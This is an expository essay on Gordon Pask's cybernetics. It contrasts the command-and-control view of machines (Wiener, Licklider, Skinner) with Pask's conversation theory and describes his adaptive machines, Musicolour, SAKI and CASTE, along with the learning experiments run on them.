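# Gordon Pask's view of machines as conversational partners rather than controlled tools

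## Gordon Pask and the command-and-control view of machines

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) was a British cybernetician who built machines that changed their behaviour in response to the people using them. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded under that name in 1948. Pask argued that interactions between people and such machines are better understood as conversation than as one-way control, in which a person decides what a machine is for and the machine does it. He changed his view over the years on whether a machine could itself take part in a conversation. In 1972 he wrote that certain interactions between people and machines count as conversations, but in 1980 he wrote that people converse through machines and not with them.

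Pask studied natural sciences at Cambridge and in 1953 set up a company, System Research Ltd, with his wife Elizabeth and his friend Robin McKinnon-Wood. Scott, who spent a six-month placement there, recalls it in *On Becoming a Cybernetician* (2019) as an independent, non-profit research organisation in Richmond, Surrey, with Pask as Research Director. The United States Army and Air Force provided much of its funding. One of its contract reports, Pask, Elstob and Mallen's *Research on Cybernetic Investigation of Learning and Perception* (1966), describes a "gregarious automaton" that has a memory and can sense how crowded its surroundings are. Pask took a doctorate in psychology at the University of London in 1964 and became a part-time professor in Brunel University's new cybernetics department in 1968. He also worked at the Open University, at universities in the United States and Canada,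 and at the Architectural Association in London.

Gordon Pask worked on teaching machines early in his career. *Gordon Pask Publications* (2023), a list of his papers, opens with two articles from April 1957, one on automatic teaching techniques and one on a machine for radar training. His best-known artwork is the *Colloquy of Mobiles*, a group of figures that moved and turned when visitors came near, which he devised for the 1968 London exhibition *Cybernetic Serendipity*. In architecture, he worked on the Fun Palace, a project of the theatre director Joan Littlewood and the architect Cedric Price. The exhibition catalogue *Pask Present catalogue* (2023) calls his machines and environments "sometimes educational, sometimes artistic, sometimes both – but always cybernetic".

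Pask's first book was *An Approach to Cybernetics* (1961). Glanville, in *Ranulph Glanville on Gordon Pask's "An Approach to Cybernetics"*, counts 128 pages and eight chapters, including chapters on control systems, teaching machines and industrial cybernetics. So Pask understood control engineering before he criticized any use of it. In 1975 he published *The Cybernetics of Human Learning and Performance*, on his psychological experiments, and *Conversation, Cognition and Learning*, on how to model a subject in order to teach it. *Conversation Theory* followed in 1976, and the annotated list *Books by Gordon Pask* describes it as recasting the earlier work into a theoretical framework.

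### Feedback and the goal-directed system

A room thermostat is enough to explain the idea from which cybernetics started. Someone turns the dial to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air at 17, and because the room is three degrees short the device switches the heating on. The air warms, the sensor warms with it, the shortfall shrinks, and at 20 degrees the heating goes off. When the room cools again the cycle restarts. If *r* stands for the wanted temperature and *y* for the measured one, the device acts on the error

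*e* = *r* − *y*

and heats whenever *e* exceeds some small margin, which keeps the boiler from flicking on and off every few seconds. Feedback is the return path in this loop, by which the result of one action governs the next.

A goal-directed system is one that compares its present state with a wanted state and acts to reduce the difference. The definition covers both people and boilers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrows an illustration from Wiener in which travellers heading for Los Angeles plan no exact route but keep reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". This breadth was a large part of the field's attraction, but it also had a drawback. According to *Pask at the Centre* (2023), a mechanical metaphor dominated early cybernetics, and writers often used it to describe animals. In the later, second-order cybernetics, which includes the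 observer in the system described, the dominant metaphor is the living thing, which writers often use to describe machines.

The thermostat's loop reduces *e*, but nothing in the loop can revise *r*. The person at the dial sets *r*, and a designer decided earlier that the thermostat would measure air temperature rather than humidity or whether anybody is at home.

### The case for fixing the goal outside the machine

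In the command-and-control view, which generalises this arrangement, people set a machine's goal and the machine carries it out. The view never had an organised school, and the writers who come closest to it all qualify their claims. There is still a good case for it, which is easiest to see in a boiler house.

An engineer who designs a regulator for a steam boiler knows which states matter (pressure, temperature, water level) and which values are safe. Because those values are set before the regulator is built, the engineer can test the regulator against them and predict how it will respond to a sudden load. If the boiler overheats, the engineer can also tell whether the hardware failed or someone specified the wrong limit and is responsible for the error. A regulator that revised its own pressure limit would make those predictions unreliable and make it less clear who was to blame for a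 failure.

The view's best-known sentence comes from Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warns that people who use a mechanical agency too fast for them to interfere with once it is running need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want, and not a mere "colorful imitation of it". All his examples involve literal obedience. The owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in the factory machinery. A machine that learns strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points even though the country is lost. In each case, people supply the purpose, and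 the harm comes from supplying the wrong one.

Yet in the same article Wiener argues against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put into it, which makes him hard to cite in support of this view. His evidence is the draughts-playing programs of the day. Such a program scores each possible move by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stops playing, reviews past games, and works out which weighting would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who wrote it, and so had escaped its maker's completely effective control. He compares the position with slavery, where the master wants a slave both clever and obedient, and writes, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

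This weakens the command-and-control view less than it first seems to. The draughts program changed its weights, but people had chosen the list of factors, and winning remained the goal throughout. Learning of this kind makes a machine's behaviour hard to predict without changing the goal its makers gave it. The more serious problem in Wiener's article is that a machine can act too fast for its operators to get the information they need to decide when to switch it off, which makes an off-switch of little use. As machines get faster and learn more, engineers are therefore less able to promise predictability and have more reason to choose the goal carefully.

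In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, tracked how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he then understood at a glance. When he compared six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, converting their results to a common measure took several hours, but he then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He acknowledged that a sample of one was thin evidence, but he needed little evidence to conclude that machines could do most of this clerical work better than he could.

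In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the "routinizable work" in between. He also saw that the computers of 1960 were not yet fit for such a partnership. Instructions to a person usually name a goal, he observed, while instructions to a computer spell out each step, so any alternative the programmer had not foreseen halted the process. He wanted machines that could accept a goal and work out their own way to reach it. This is a more ambitious version of the command-and-control view than the thermostat offers, since the person still sets the goal but no longer controls how the machine reaches it.

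Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was ready to concede that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does. The interval before then might be 10, 15 or 500 years. He also hoped that working with a computer would come to resemble working with a colleague whose abilities complement one's own, which differs from giving orders to a tool. His allocation of goals to people is best read as a judgement about what people and machines were each good at in 1960, rather than a principle about what a machine is.

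B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist known for his work on how rewards shape behaviour, brought this view into the classroom. *Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) describes a machine that takes the student through many small steps, called frames, in "a carefully prescribed order". Six frames teach a child to spell *manufacture*. The child copies the word, then the part it shares with *factory*, then the part it shares with *manual*, fills in missing letters in the next two frames, and finally writes the whole word in a sentence. In the version for older students, they write an answer on a paper strip and lift a lever to uncover the correct one. If the two match, they move the lever sideways, and that frame does not appear again.

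Skinner put the programmer in charge. "The machine itself, of course, does not teach", he wrote; it puts the student in touch with the person who composed the material, and lets one programmer reach any number of students. He compared it to a private tutor because the student is always busy, moves on only after grasping the last point, and learns at once whether an answer is right. Students also have some influence. Skinner called the student the "final authority" on a program, because the programmer studies wrong answers and rewrites the frames that cause them. He said one or two revisions based on a few dozen responses greatly improve a program. This is real feedback, but it takes effect only in the next version of the program, and it can change how students reach the goal but not the goal itself.

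The early results were encouraging but weak. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates worked through about 1,400 frames of a course on human behaviour, and most felt that they had learned more, in less time and with less effort, than by ordinary methods. Skinner did not test them on the material, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet attempted a large-scale evaluation. Hack Education (2015) quotes the writer Bob Johnstone, who says that children hated programmed instruction, especially the bright ones, and that some sabotaged the equipment with chewing gum. Such anecdotes don't show how much anyone learned, but they do bear on the claim that the machine resembles a good tutor, because Johnstone's pupils hated the rigid format, and a tutor can change the subject when a pupil is bored. Pask's teaching machines, by contrast, adapted to the learner during the lesson.

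### What Pask granted

Pask accepted much of this view. In *MACHINES THAT INTERACT WITH MEN* (1963), he credited Skinner with realising the potential of teaching machines for programmed learning, and he treated the machines as a natural development of experimental psychology. In 1966 he called the "Black Box" approach amply justified in control engineering. This approach ignores a system's inner workings and considers only how its outputs follow from its inputs. It works well for a boiler because the engineer has already settled which inputs and outputs matter.

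In 1969 Pask agreed with the engineer's standpoint where the task is to build an artefact, and in 1980 he granted that a calculator ought to behave as a plain machine. That seems reasonable, because if a calculator gives 54 for seven times eight, its owner concludes that it is broken and does not try to find out how it reached that answer.

Pask still thought command and control was the right way to treat a large class of devices after he had developed his theory of conversation. His remark about the calculator comes four years after *Conversation Theory*. He disputed how far that class extends.

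In Skinner's spelling lesson, the machine regulates the pupil as a thermostat regulates the air in a room. This causes a problem because a pupil, unlike air, can form goals. The second frame mentions that *manufacture* and *factory* share a part that comes from an old word for making. Suppose a child reads this and wants to know which other words have it. The child now has a goal that the programmer did not set, and the machine, which checks letters against a stored answer, cannot register it. At most it will record a slow or wrong response.

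A defender of the command-and-control view can reply that the programmer can write more frames. Skinner thought that even thinking could be analysed as behaviour and produced "according to specifications". On that account, a person who learns is harder to regulate than a room because there are more states to track, but the same method works. This reply assumes that someone outside the exchange can still specify which states matter and which state is wanted. That assumption is safe for a boiler, but the two views differ on whether it holds for a person who learns and forms new goals along the way.

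## How Pask argued from goals and observers to conversation

A pupil who starts to wonder about word origins during a spelling drill has a goal that nobody assigned. In several papers between 1966 and 1980, Pask argued for treating such a pupil as a participant. His argument starts with the tools of control engineering.

### A hierarchy of controllers

In 1966 Pask described a hierarchical control model, which he labelled the C model. A hierarchy of this kind stacks loops like the thermostat's on top of one another, so that each loop sets the wanted value for the loop below. Consider a driver who has to reach a town by six. The bottom loop compares the car's speed with a wanted speed and moves the accelerator. The loop above it compares the expected arrival time with six o'clock and raises or lowers the wanted speed. If *r*₁ and *y*₁ are the wanted and actual speeds, and *r*₂ and *y*₂ the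 wanted and expected arrival times, the bottom loop acts on

*e*₁ = *r*₁ − *y*₁

while the upper loop changes *r*₁ so as to shrink

*e*₂ = *r*₂ − *y*₂.

This improves on the room thermostat, but the stack can revise every goal except the top one. A third loop could adjust *r*₂, but something else would then have to set *r*₃.

This causes no trouble for a boiler, but Pask judged that the C model fails for people, so he added a component for language and discourse and called the result the M model. Suppose a passenger tells the driver that the coast road is beautiful at this time of year. The driver may give up on six o'clock, ask how much longer the coast road takes, or say no. The remark does not set the driver's goal the way turning a dial would, because the driver is free to refuse and may even talk the passenger out of the idea.

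Someone who prefers the C model can always add a loop afterwards, such as one that keeps the passenger content, to make the hierarchy fit whatever the driver did. So the driver's case does not rule out describing a person with a hierarchy. It is a stronger objection to designing one in advance, when the designer has to write down all the loops before anyone has mentioned the coast.

### Purpose for a system and purpose of a system

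In 1969 Pask argued that a system's purpose is supplied by an observer. For example, a tenant may think a thermostat is for keeping the room comfortable, while the landlord thinks the same thermostat is for stopping the pipes from freezing, and the person who pays the bill thinks it is for saving gas. The thermostat's behaviour on a cold night may fit all three accounts.

Pask separated the purpose *for* a system, which somebody outside it has in mind, from the purpose *of* a system, which is the system's own goal. Engineers can treat the two as identical in a boiler regulator because they built it to do what they wanted. In a classroom the two can easily differ. The teacher may want the pupil to learn to spell *manufacture*, while the pupil may want to finish before lunch.

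Pask called a system taciturn if an observer has to work out the system's own goal by watching it. A language-oriented system can state its goals, and an observer who shares its language can ask about them or propose new ones. Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, gives living organisms as examples of taciturn systems, and people and social groups as examples of language-oriented ones. The observer of a language-oriented system takes part in what they observe, and can address the system as "you" and speak of "we".

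A frog is a clear case of a taciturn system. Jerome Lettvin and Humberto Maturana studied how the frog's eye responds to what is in front of it, and Pangaro (2003), in *The Past-Future of Cybernetics*, describes their paper as treating the frog as a goal-directed system, down to the cells of its retina. That account may well be right, but the frog cannot confirm or correct it. A person can be treated either way. A doctor taking a patient's pulse treats the body as taciturn, then asks the patient where it hurts.

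The distinction makes the complaint about Skinner's machine more exact. Skinner's programmer studied pupils' errors and rewrote the frames, which is how an observer deals with a taciturn system, but the pupils could have told him what they were trying to do. An observer of a language-oriented system can both ask and watch, so asking pupils about their goals would not have stopped him from studying their errors. A defender of the method could fairly argue that people often misreport their goals and that their errors are better evidence than their explanations, but this gives no reason to refuse to ask.

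Pask also thought that a designer could leave a machine's goal partly open. The architect Usman Haque, in *The Architectural Relevance of Gordon Pask* (2007), quotes Pask describing "a machine with an underspecified goal, the system that evolves". Pask thought this notion was quite unlike the machines of the Industrial Revolution and closer to biology. He added that he might be wrong to call such a thing a machine, and by 1980 he had formally denied that it was one. Leaving a goal open reduces the danger that worried Wiener, but designers cannot test a machine against an incomplete goal.

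### The house as an environment that cooperates

Pask applied these ideas to buildings in "The Architectural Relevance of Cybernetics", also published in 1969. The architect Le Corbusier had called the house a machine for living in. Pask complained that architects understood this machine as a tool that serves the inhabitant. He expected an environment "with which the inhabitant cooperates" to replace the tool. A blog post of the same name, *The Architectural Relevance of Cybernetics* (2015), lists some of his predictions. The house would anticipate what its residents do and hold their interest, and computers would change the qualities of its surfaces in response to sensors.

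In Pask's account, the architect of such a place states a goal, nearly always underspecified, for the environment and picks the materials. The architect also decides which features stay constant, what the environment will learn about, and how it will adapt and develop. In the thermostat's terms, the architect sets the limits within which *r* may change instead of choosing its value.

Pask then proposed to "turn the design paradigm in upon itself" and apply it to the relationship between a designer and the system being designed. A designer who uses a computer as an assistant has roughly the same relationship to it as an inhabitant has to a responsive house. He kept the engineer's word "controller" for this relationship but described the controller as a mixture of catalyst, crutch, memory and arbiter. He called design itself the control of control. In 1969, then, Pask still described people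 and machines in terms of control, but he had changed the controller's job from enforcing a goal to helping a goal develop.

In a passage from the architecture paper quoted by Werner (2019), Pask allows that a computer program might mimic some aspects of architectural design, provided it can learn "about and from architects" and experiment in their language. By their language he meant plans, material specifications and condensed versions of clients' comments.

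The paper is a forecast and a programme for designers, and it reports no trial in which people lived in a cooperative house. It also uses "cooperates" loosely. A heating system that learns when the residents come home fits part of the description, but the residents cannot discuss with it whether warmth matters more than the gas bill. Pask praised Antoni Gaudí's Park Güell in Barcelona as highly cybernetic because its layout guides visitors as they explore and keeps surprising them, although the park does not adapt to anybody. Calling a place cybernetic therefore does not show that it is anyone's partner, and Pask needed a stricter account of what partners do.

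### Communication and conversation

He gave one in 1980, when he distinguished communication from conversation. He used "communication" to mean the transmission and transformation of signals, which people value for accuracy. An engineer can measure the accuracy of a telephone line by comparing what went in with what came out. If 3 symbols in 1,000 arrive wrong, the error rate is 0.3 per cent. Conversation is the sharing of concepts between participants who remain distinct, and people value it for agreement. A perfect line doesn't guarantee agreement, and old friends can settle a plan in a few words even on a bad one.

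Ernst von Glasersfeld, a psychologist close to Pask's circle, explained why accurate signals are not enough to convey meaning. In a passage that Scott quotes, he writes that language creates the illusion that ideas travel from speaker to listener, when each has to build the meaning from their own experience. Ranulph Glanville, who studied with Pask, draws a related distinction between communication by code and communication by conversation in *And he was magic* (2001), and argues that conversation is more basic. He sees Pask's main contribution as the idea that cybernetics is about interaction rather than action and reaction.

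Pask's own example concerns a circle. One participant, A, makes a circle with a compass. A fixes the point, opens the legs to a radius *r* and swings the pencil through a full turn, which marks every point on the paper at distance *r* from the centre:

*x*² + *y*² = *r*²

The other participant, B, slices a solid cylinder. On the curved surface of an upright cylinder of radius *r*, *x*² + *y*² = *r*² at every height *z*. The edge of a level cut has the same equation, so B also gets a circle. If B cuts at a slant, the edge is an ellipse.

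Before they talk, A and B can each hold up a circle, and a bystander who compares the two will find that they match. For Pask the match is not yet agreement. A concept in his theory is closer to a procedure for bringing something about than to a picture in the head, and A and B have different procedures. They agree when each can carry out part of the other's. With a prime to mark a method that someone has taken over at least in part, the change looks like this:

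| | Before the conversation | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | compass | compass, slice′ |
| B | slice | slice, compass′ |

This is a harder test than asking people whether they agree. A teacher could apply it by taking away A's compass, giving A a broom handle and a saw, and asking for a circle. If A saws at a slant and cannot see why the result is wrong, A has learned that B's method exists but not how it works.

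A and B also have to stay distinct. If B drops slicing and uses the compass exactly as A does, only one method remains, and A has gained nothing from B. Agreement needs at least two participants, each contributing something of their own. Each is also likely to understand the other's method from a different starting point. A may see the cylinder as a stack of compass circles, while B may see the compass as a way to trace the edge of a slice without cutting. Distinct participants need not have separate bodies, because Pask allowed that a point of view within one brain could be a participant.

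For Pask, participants in a conversation may reach agreement by commanding and obeying as well as by question and answer. B can tell A to clamp the cylinder, hold the saw level and cut. If A can then do the job unaided, the orders have helped to bring A towards agreement. If A follows every order but still cannot repeat the cut, B has successfully controlled A and obtained a circle without the two agreeing about anything.

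Pask's dispute with the command-and-control view is therefore about what an exchange produces and who changes during it, not about the grammar of the sentences. Skinner's spelling frames meet at most half of his test. The child may adopt the programmer's way of spelling *manufacture*, but during the lesson the programmer adopts nothing of the child's way of thinking about the word.

Pask's definition has a weakness. It requires each participant to be able to carry out *part* of the other's method, but the circle example does not settle how large a part. The example also comes from geometry, where anyone can inspect the result and tell a circle from an ellipse. Two people discussing whether a punishment was fair may each learn to follow the other's reasoning, but they have no similar result to inspect to see whether they have followed it correctly. The test is clearest where participants can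 show what they have understood by making or doing something.

### Von Foerster and the observer

Pask developed much of this alongside Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who had moved to the University of Illinois. They met in 1958 at Namur in Belgium. That year von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois, which he directed until he retired in 1976. Pask was one of many visiting scholars he invited there. Their joint paper on self-organising systems appeared in the journal *Cybernetica* in 1960–61. Pask also contributed several papers to the next Namur congress, in 1961, and *Gordon Pask Publications* lists one of them as "Interaction between Man and an Adaptive Machine".

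A self-organising system is, roughly, one that becomes more orderly as it runs. Von Foerster gave this a measure in a paper of 1960. Let *H* be the disorder of a system, in the sense of how uncertain an observer is about its state, and let *H*ₘ be the greatest disorder possible given the states the observer has listed. The order in the system is then

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*ₘ

and the system organises itself for as long as *R* rises. With eight possible states *H*ₘ is 3 bits, and if *H* is 2 bits, *R* is one third. Now suppose the system grows so that it has sixteen possible states, while *H* stays at 2 bits. *H*ₘ becomes 4 bits and *R* rises to one half. The order has increased even though the observer is no more certain about the state than before.

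Somebody has to draw up the list of states, so the observer enters this measure from the start. Scott reads the 1960 paper as an argument that a truly self-organising system will always outgrow the frame of reference an observer uses to model it. Such a system is unpredictable in principle unless training or some other constraint makes it predictable. Von Foerster called a system with this kind of predictability a trivial machine. Its output depends only on its present input, *y* = *f*(*x*). In a non-trivial machine the output also depends on an internal state *z*, which each input can change:

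*y* = *F*(*x*, *z*), and the next *z* = *G*(*x*, *z*)

A pupil is non-trivial in the sense that they can answer the same question differently the second time. A drill that rewards only the stored answer is an attempt to make the pupil trivial for the length of the lesson.

In 1974 von Foerster drew a general distinction between first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, which studies observing systems. Cyberneticians now cite him for this distinction, which he also applied to the field itself. Glanville explains in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004) that von Foerster's book and course *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* used cybernetic techniques to analyse cybernetic texts.

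Pangaro tells a story that shows how including the observer can improve a theory. Early in his career, von Foerster compared his theory of memory with a curve from the 1880s by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, which showed how fast people forget what they have memorised. The two did not match, because Ebbinghaus had tested recall at intervals and each test made people remember the material again. Once von Foerster allowed for the effect of the tests, his theory fitted the data. First-order cybernetics works well where observers can safely ignore their effect on what they measure, as someone reading a boiler's pressure gauge usually can.

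Pask wrote about observers and purposes in 1969, five years before von Foerster drew his distinction, so he cannot simply have taken it from von Foerster and applied it to teaching and design. Scott, who worked for Pask, recalls that Pask's group met Maturana and the philosopher Gotthard Günther from the Illinois laboratory at a small conference on self-referential systems, held in a London hotel suite in the early 1970s. Von Foerster could not attend the conference, which took place shortly after Pask's theory of conversation had taken shape.

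Yet the two men had been exchanging ideas since 1958, and Scott also thinks that conversation theory would arguably not exist without von Foerster's leadership. Pask acknowledged this debt in a 1992 text for Ars Electronica, recalling how he and others at von Foerster's laboratory had "toyed with the idea of self-organisation" some thirty years earlier. He wrote that these notions turned work on adaptive human-machine systems at his own laboratory and at Brunel into conversation theory. He named von Foerster's idea as the source of his theories in the title of the last paper he wrote, *Heinz von Foerster's Self Organization, the Progenitor of Conversation and Interaction Theories* (1996). Its abstract describes more than three decades of work, some of it together and some in separate laboratories.

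Von Foerster admired Pask in turn. He calls him "Mister Cybernetics" in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, and he once opened a keynote lecture in Montreal by declaring himself a Paskian. Pangaro, who was there, notes that Pask was hoping for a job at the university hosting the conference, so the declaration is better evidence of friendship than of intellectual debt. Pangaro tried to trace a clear line of influence from von Foerster to Pask and Maturana, but concluded that this was "irretrievably and inevitably impossible".

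Their published contributions are easier to separate. Von Foerster supplied the measure of self-organisation and the general distinction between observed and observing systems, from which he drew the ethical conclusion that observers are responsible for the descriptions they give. Pask described what happens when the observer and the observed can talk to each other, including whose purpose is being pursued, how either of them can find out, and what it takes for them to agree.

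The division matters because some of Pask's readers may expect second-order cybernetics to make the machine a partner, and including the observer in the description does not do that by itself. A physicist who dips a warm thermometer into a small flask of cold water has to allow for the heat the thermometer adds. The corrected description includes the act of measuring, but this does not make the water a participant. Non-triviality does not help much either. The draughts program that beat its author was non-trivial, but it could not discuss whether winning was a worthwhile goal.

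A defender of the partner view could answer that once the observer is part of the system, nobody stands outside it with the authority to say what the machine is for. This is partly right, because the purpose for a machine is always somebody's choice, and whoever makes that choice has to answer for it. But it does not follow that the machine has a purpose of its own, which Pask distinguished from the purpose for it in 1969, or that a person and a machine could pass his test with the compass and the cylinder.

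## What Pask's machines did and who set their goals

Pask built most of his adaptive machines before he devised his test with the compass and the cylinder, and he did not build them to pass it. They still show how far a person could change a machine's behaviour and who set its goals.

### Musicolour

Musicolour was a light show that responded to live music. Pask built the first version in 1953 and developed it over the next four years with McKinnon-Wood, their wives and others. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) describes how a microphone picked up the music and up to eight filters analysed its pitch, attack and rhythm. Each filter fed a device that put out a 1 if the averaged sound in that filter was above a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. The threshold drifted towards the recent average of that sound, so a long, steady note soon stopped registering.

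These ones and zeros controlled when the lights came on. The filter's setting, one of eight, determined the pattern or colour. Musicolour favoured settings that made a filter's output differ from the others, and settings it had not used for some time. If a pianist kept repeating a phrase, the lights would therefore stop responding while the machine searched for something new, which Pask called boredom.

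Pask did not fix which notes produced which colours. Performers built up these links as they played, for example by reinforcing a pattern they liked to see with high notes, and Pask found the machine "eminently trainable". He also reported that an experienced performer came to think of the machine as an extension of himself. That is an odd way to describe a partner, since a violinist might say the same of a bow.

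The performer could change which sights went with which sounds, but not the rule Pask had built in that repetition loses its effect. *Looping-through* shows the machine comparing the music with a goal-state and with a memory of what came before. But nobody had specified a performance for the musician and the lights to reach. Bird and Di Paolo describe the search for a stable interaction as an end in itself, which makes Musicolour a poor fit for the command-and-control view.

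The evidence for this partnership comes mostly from Pask, who called his own studies of how the lights affected performers "rough and ready". He was frank about the failures, including a 1955 show with Musicolour and marionettes that closed after a week of technical problems. The machine did well at Churchill's Club, a small London venue where people danced to the music and the lights, but it then moved to a ballroom in Streatham that held several thousand. Exit signs and other distractions drew the dancers' eyes away, and Pask admitted that in such places it became just "another fancy lighting effect". Whether the machine acted as a partner therefore depended on its setting as well as its design.

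### SAKI and the working standard

In 1956 Gordon Pask, Elizabeth Pask and McKinnon-Wood applied for a patent on an "Apparatus for Assisting an Operator in Performing a Skill". It covered SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, which taught people to use a Hollerith key punch, a one-handed, twelve-key device for punching data into cards. SAKI showed the trainee a character, and a light in a panel laid out like the keyboard showed which key to press.

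SAKI timed every correct response and stored the time as an electrical charge, which was higher for faster responses. After the trainee completed four lines of 24 characters, SAKI repeated the line with the slowest average. As the trainee got faster at a character, SAKI allowed less time for it and dimmed its light until the light no longer came on. If the trainee then started making mistakes, the light and the extra time came back. Pask's team adjusted each character separately because an early prototype, which raised the difficulty of a whole line at once, had made the exercise swing between too hard and too easy.

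Hack Education contrasts this design with the programmed instruction that bored clever pupils. SAKI adapted the exercise to the individual within minutes. According to Bird and Di Paolo, a novice who trained for two 35-minute sessions each working day reached expert speed, between 7,000 and 10,000 key presses an hour, in four to six weeks. They cite Pask's estimate that SAKI cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent. Pask had a commercial interest in the machine, but its principle has some outside support. Gaines, who described SAKI's method in his own work on adaptive trainers, cites a 1964 experiment by Hudson in which operators trained better at moderate difficulty than at an easier or harder level.

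SAKI trained people to reach a set speed and accuracy, a goal that Bird and Di Paolo say Pask added for commercial reasons. The trainee's performance changed the pace, the prompts and the choice of exercise, but couldn't change the goal. Pask's friend Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, tried the machine and admired it. He described feedback adjusting every variable towards the goal and concluded, "In short, you are being conditioned."

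Pask, however, thought that people who used SAKI wanted to reach a stable relationship with the machine more than they wanted a score. If he was right, the trainees were after something closer to a good game, even though SAKI was meant to produce punch operators.

### Trainees who made mistakes on purpose

In a paper for a cybernetics congress at Namur, Pask (1967) wrote that "Teaching is the control of learning", and he explained this in four steps:

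1. People learn to control their surroundings by solving the problems these present.
2. A teacher temporarily adds an outside control loop, which gives the learner feedback.
3. The loop helps the learner, but withdraws its help as the learner improves, because otherwise there would be too little left to learn.
4. Teacher and learner need more than one level of discussion. They should exchange problems and answers, but also comments on how the teaching is going.

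His adaptive machines managed the first three steps but had trouble with the fourth. A machine for teaching teleprinting kept 160 records, five measures of proficiency for each of 32 kinds of stimulus. These described the trainee's performance in detail, but the trainee could contribute to them only by pressing keys.

Some trainees worked out how such a machine chose its exercises and tried to take over the teaching strategy by deliberately making errors that the machine would treat as signs of difficulty. Pask wrote that such responses were "illegal" within the terms of the system, but he did not blame the trainees. He thought people naturally look for something new and try to control it, so he concluded that the designers had to improve their machines.

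His remedy was the "adaptive metasystem", which let the trainee propose different problems or a different way of teaching. The machine gave the trainee more control over the next step if earlier proposals had brought the goal of the course closer, and less if they had not. A novice had no control, a partly trained student might have some, and a fully proficient one lost it again because there was nothing left to learn.

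Pask considered this interaction "in all relevant respects" identical with a conversation. This description is too generous by the standard he set out in 1980. The trainee could now argue, in a mechanical way, about how to reach the goal, but the machine used that same goal to decide how much the trainee's opinion counted. Pask pointed out that human instructors also accept a student's proposals only if they expect them to help, but a student can sometimes persuade an instructor to change what the course covers.

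### Figures that did not need an operator

The *Colloquy of Mobiles* consisted of five figures hung from the ceiling of the 1968 exhibition, and had no lesson to teach. Pask called two of the figures male and three female. Each male had two drives that built up. To satisfy a drive, it sent out a beam of light and searched for a female whose mirror would reflect the beam back to the right spot on its body. The males competed with each other, and the figures also signalled by sound. Visitors could join in with torches and mirrors, either by standing in for a figure or by interrupting an exchange.

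Pask had fixed the drives, and visitors could not change them. The figures also carried on when nobody was there, so visitors were not their operators. A visitor with a torch joined an exchange already under way and had to find out which signals worked.

Pask acknowledged that the figures could not interpret the patterns of light and sound they produced. He hoped that visitors, who could, would start to steer the figures towards patterns they found pleasing, but he wrote that he did not know whether this would happen. The work shows that people and machines can influence one another without either giving orders, although only the visitors could understand the result.

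### CASTE and the demand for an explanation

CASTE, the Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment, let the student choose more. Pask built it with Bernard Scott. *Gordon Pask’s Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory* (2024) dates his course assembly systems, including CASTE and the later THOUGHTSTICKER, to between the late 1960s and the 1980s. People who knew the subject first drew a map of its topics, with links showing how one topic could follow from others. The student chose a topic to aim for and a route to it. CASTE recorded which topics the student explored and how certain the student was about them. A topic counted as understood only when the student could explain it and derive it from other topics.

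The student chose a goal, but from a map that somebody else had drawn, and Pask set the standard for understanding. In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) puts "participant" in quotation marks when he describes the machine's part, and writes that through such a device the student "talks to himself" under the restrictions it imposes.

Requiring an explanation seems to have worked. Eleven A-level students at a grammar school used INTUITION, a related system, to study probability under this rule. They averaged 96.5 per cent on a written test and took 9.3 minutes per topic. Ten students who had the same map but only had to answer multiple-choice questions correctly averaged 67.7 per cent and took 12.2 minutes. The groups were small, and the eleven were selected from 56 users because school timetables had spoiled many of the other records.

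### Serialists, holists and matched teaching

Pask and Scott noticed that students took one of two kinds of route through these maps. Serialists worked on one topic at a time and moved on only when they were certain of it. Holists worked on several at once and looked for broad relations between them. One subject was the classification of an imaginary animal, the Gandlemuller. A serialist might ask which kind of Gandlemuller has no "sprongs", while a holist might ask whether the kinds with mounds outnumber another group, the "Plongers". Some holists invented facts to help them. One remembered the gentle kinds as those that scientists had discovered first, although the material didn't mention temperament or discovery.

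Pask and Scott then tested how matching a lesson to a student's strategy affects learning. In an early experiment, eight students learned from a text that matched their strategy and eight from one that did not. The matched students averaged more than 29 points out of 30 on a retention test, and the mismatched students averaged less than 14.

Pask repeated the experiment with 62 students from two polytechnics. He first let them learn a subject freely and classified them as "operation learners", who tended towards a serialist approach, or "comprehension learners", who tended towards a holist one. About two weeks later they began work on programmed texts. Each student received one matched and one mismatched text, on different subjects, and the whole experiment took 20 to 24 hours per student. In the first group of 32, the average scores for the Gandlemuller lesson were:

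| | Serialist text | Holist text |
|---|---|---|
| Operation learners | 90.9% (9 students) | 33.0% (9 students) |
| Comprehension learners | 45.6% (7 students) | 91.0% (7 students) |

Each text worked well for one group and badly for the other. Pask also reported that every student did better on the matched text than on the mismatched one.

Differences this large are unusual in education, and they may not generalise. Pask's team designed the texts to suit opposite strategies and dropped the students, under 10 per cent, who adopted no clear strategy. Pask thought his conversational systems produced the sharp division between serialists and holists by forcing students to commit to a strategy. In ordinary study he expected a difference of degree, and he called students who could work both ways "versatile". So the results are good evidence that an unsuitable text can ruin a lesson, but weaker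 evidence that schools should sort pupils by type.

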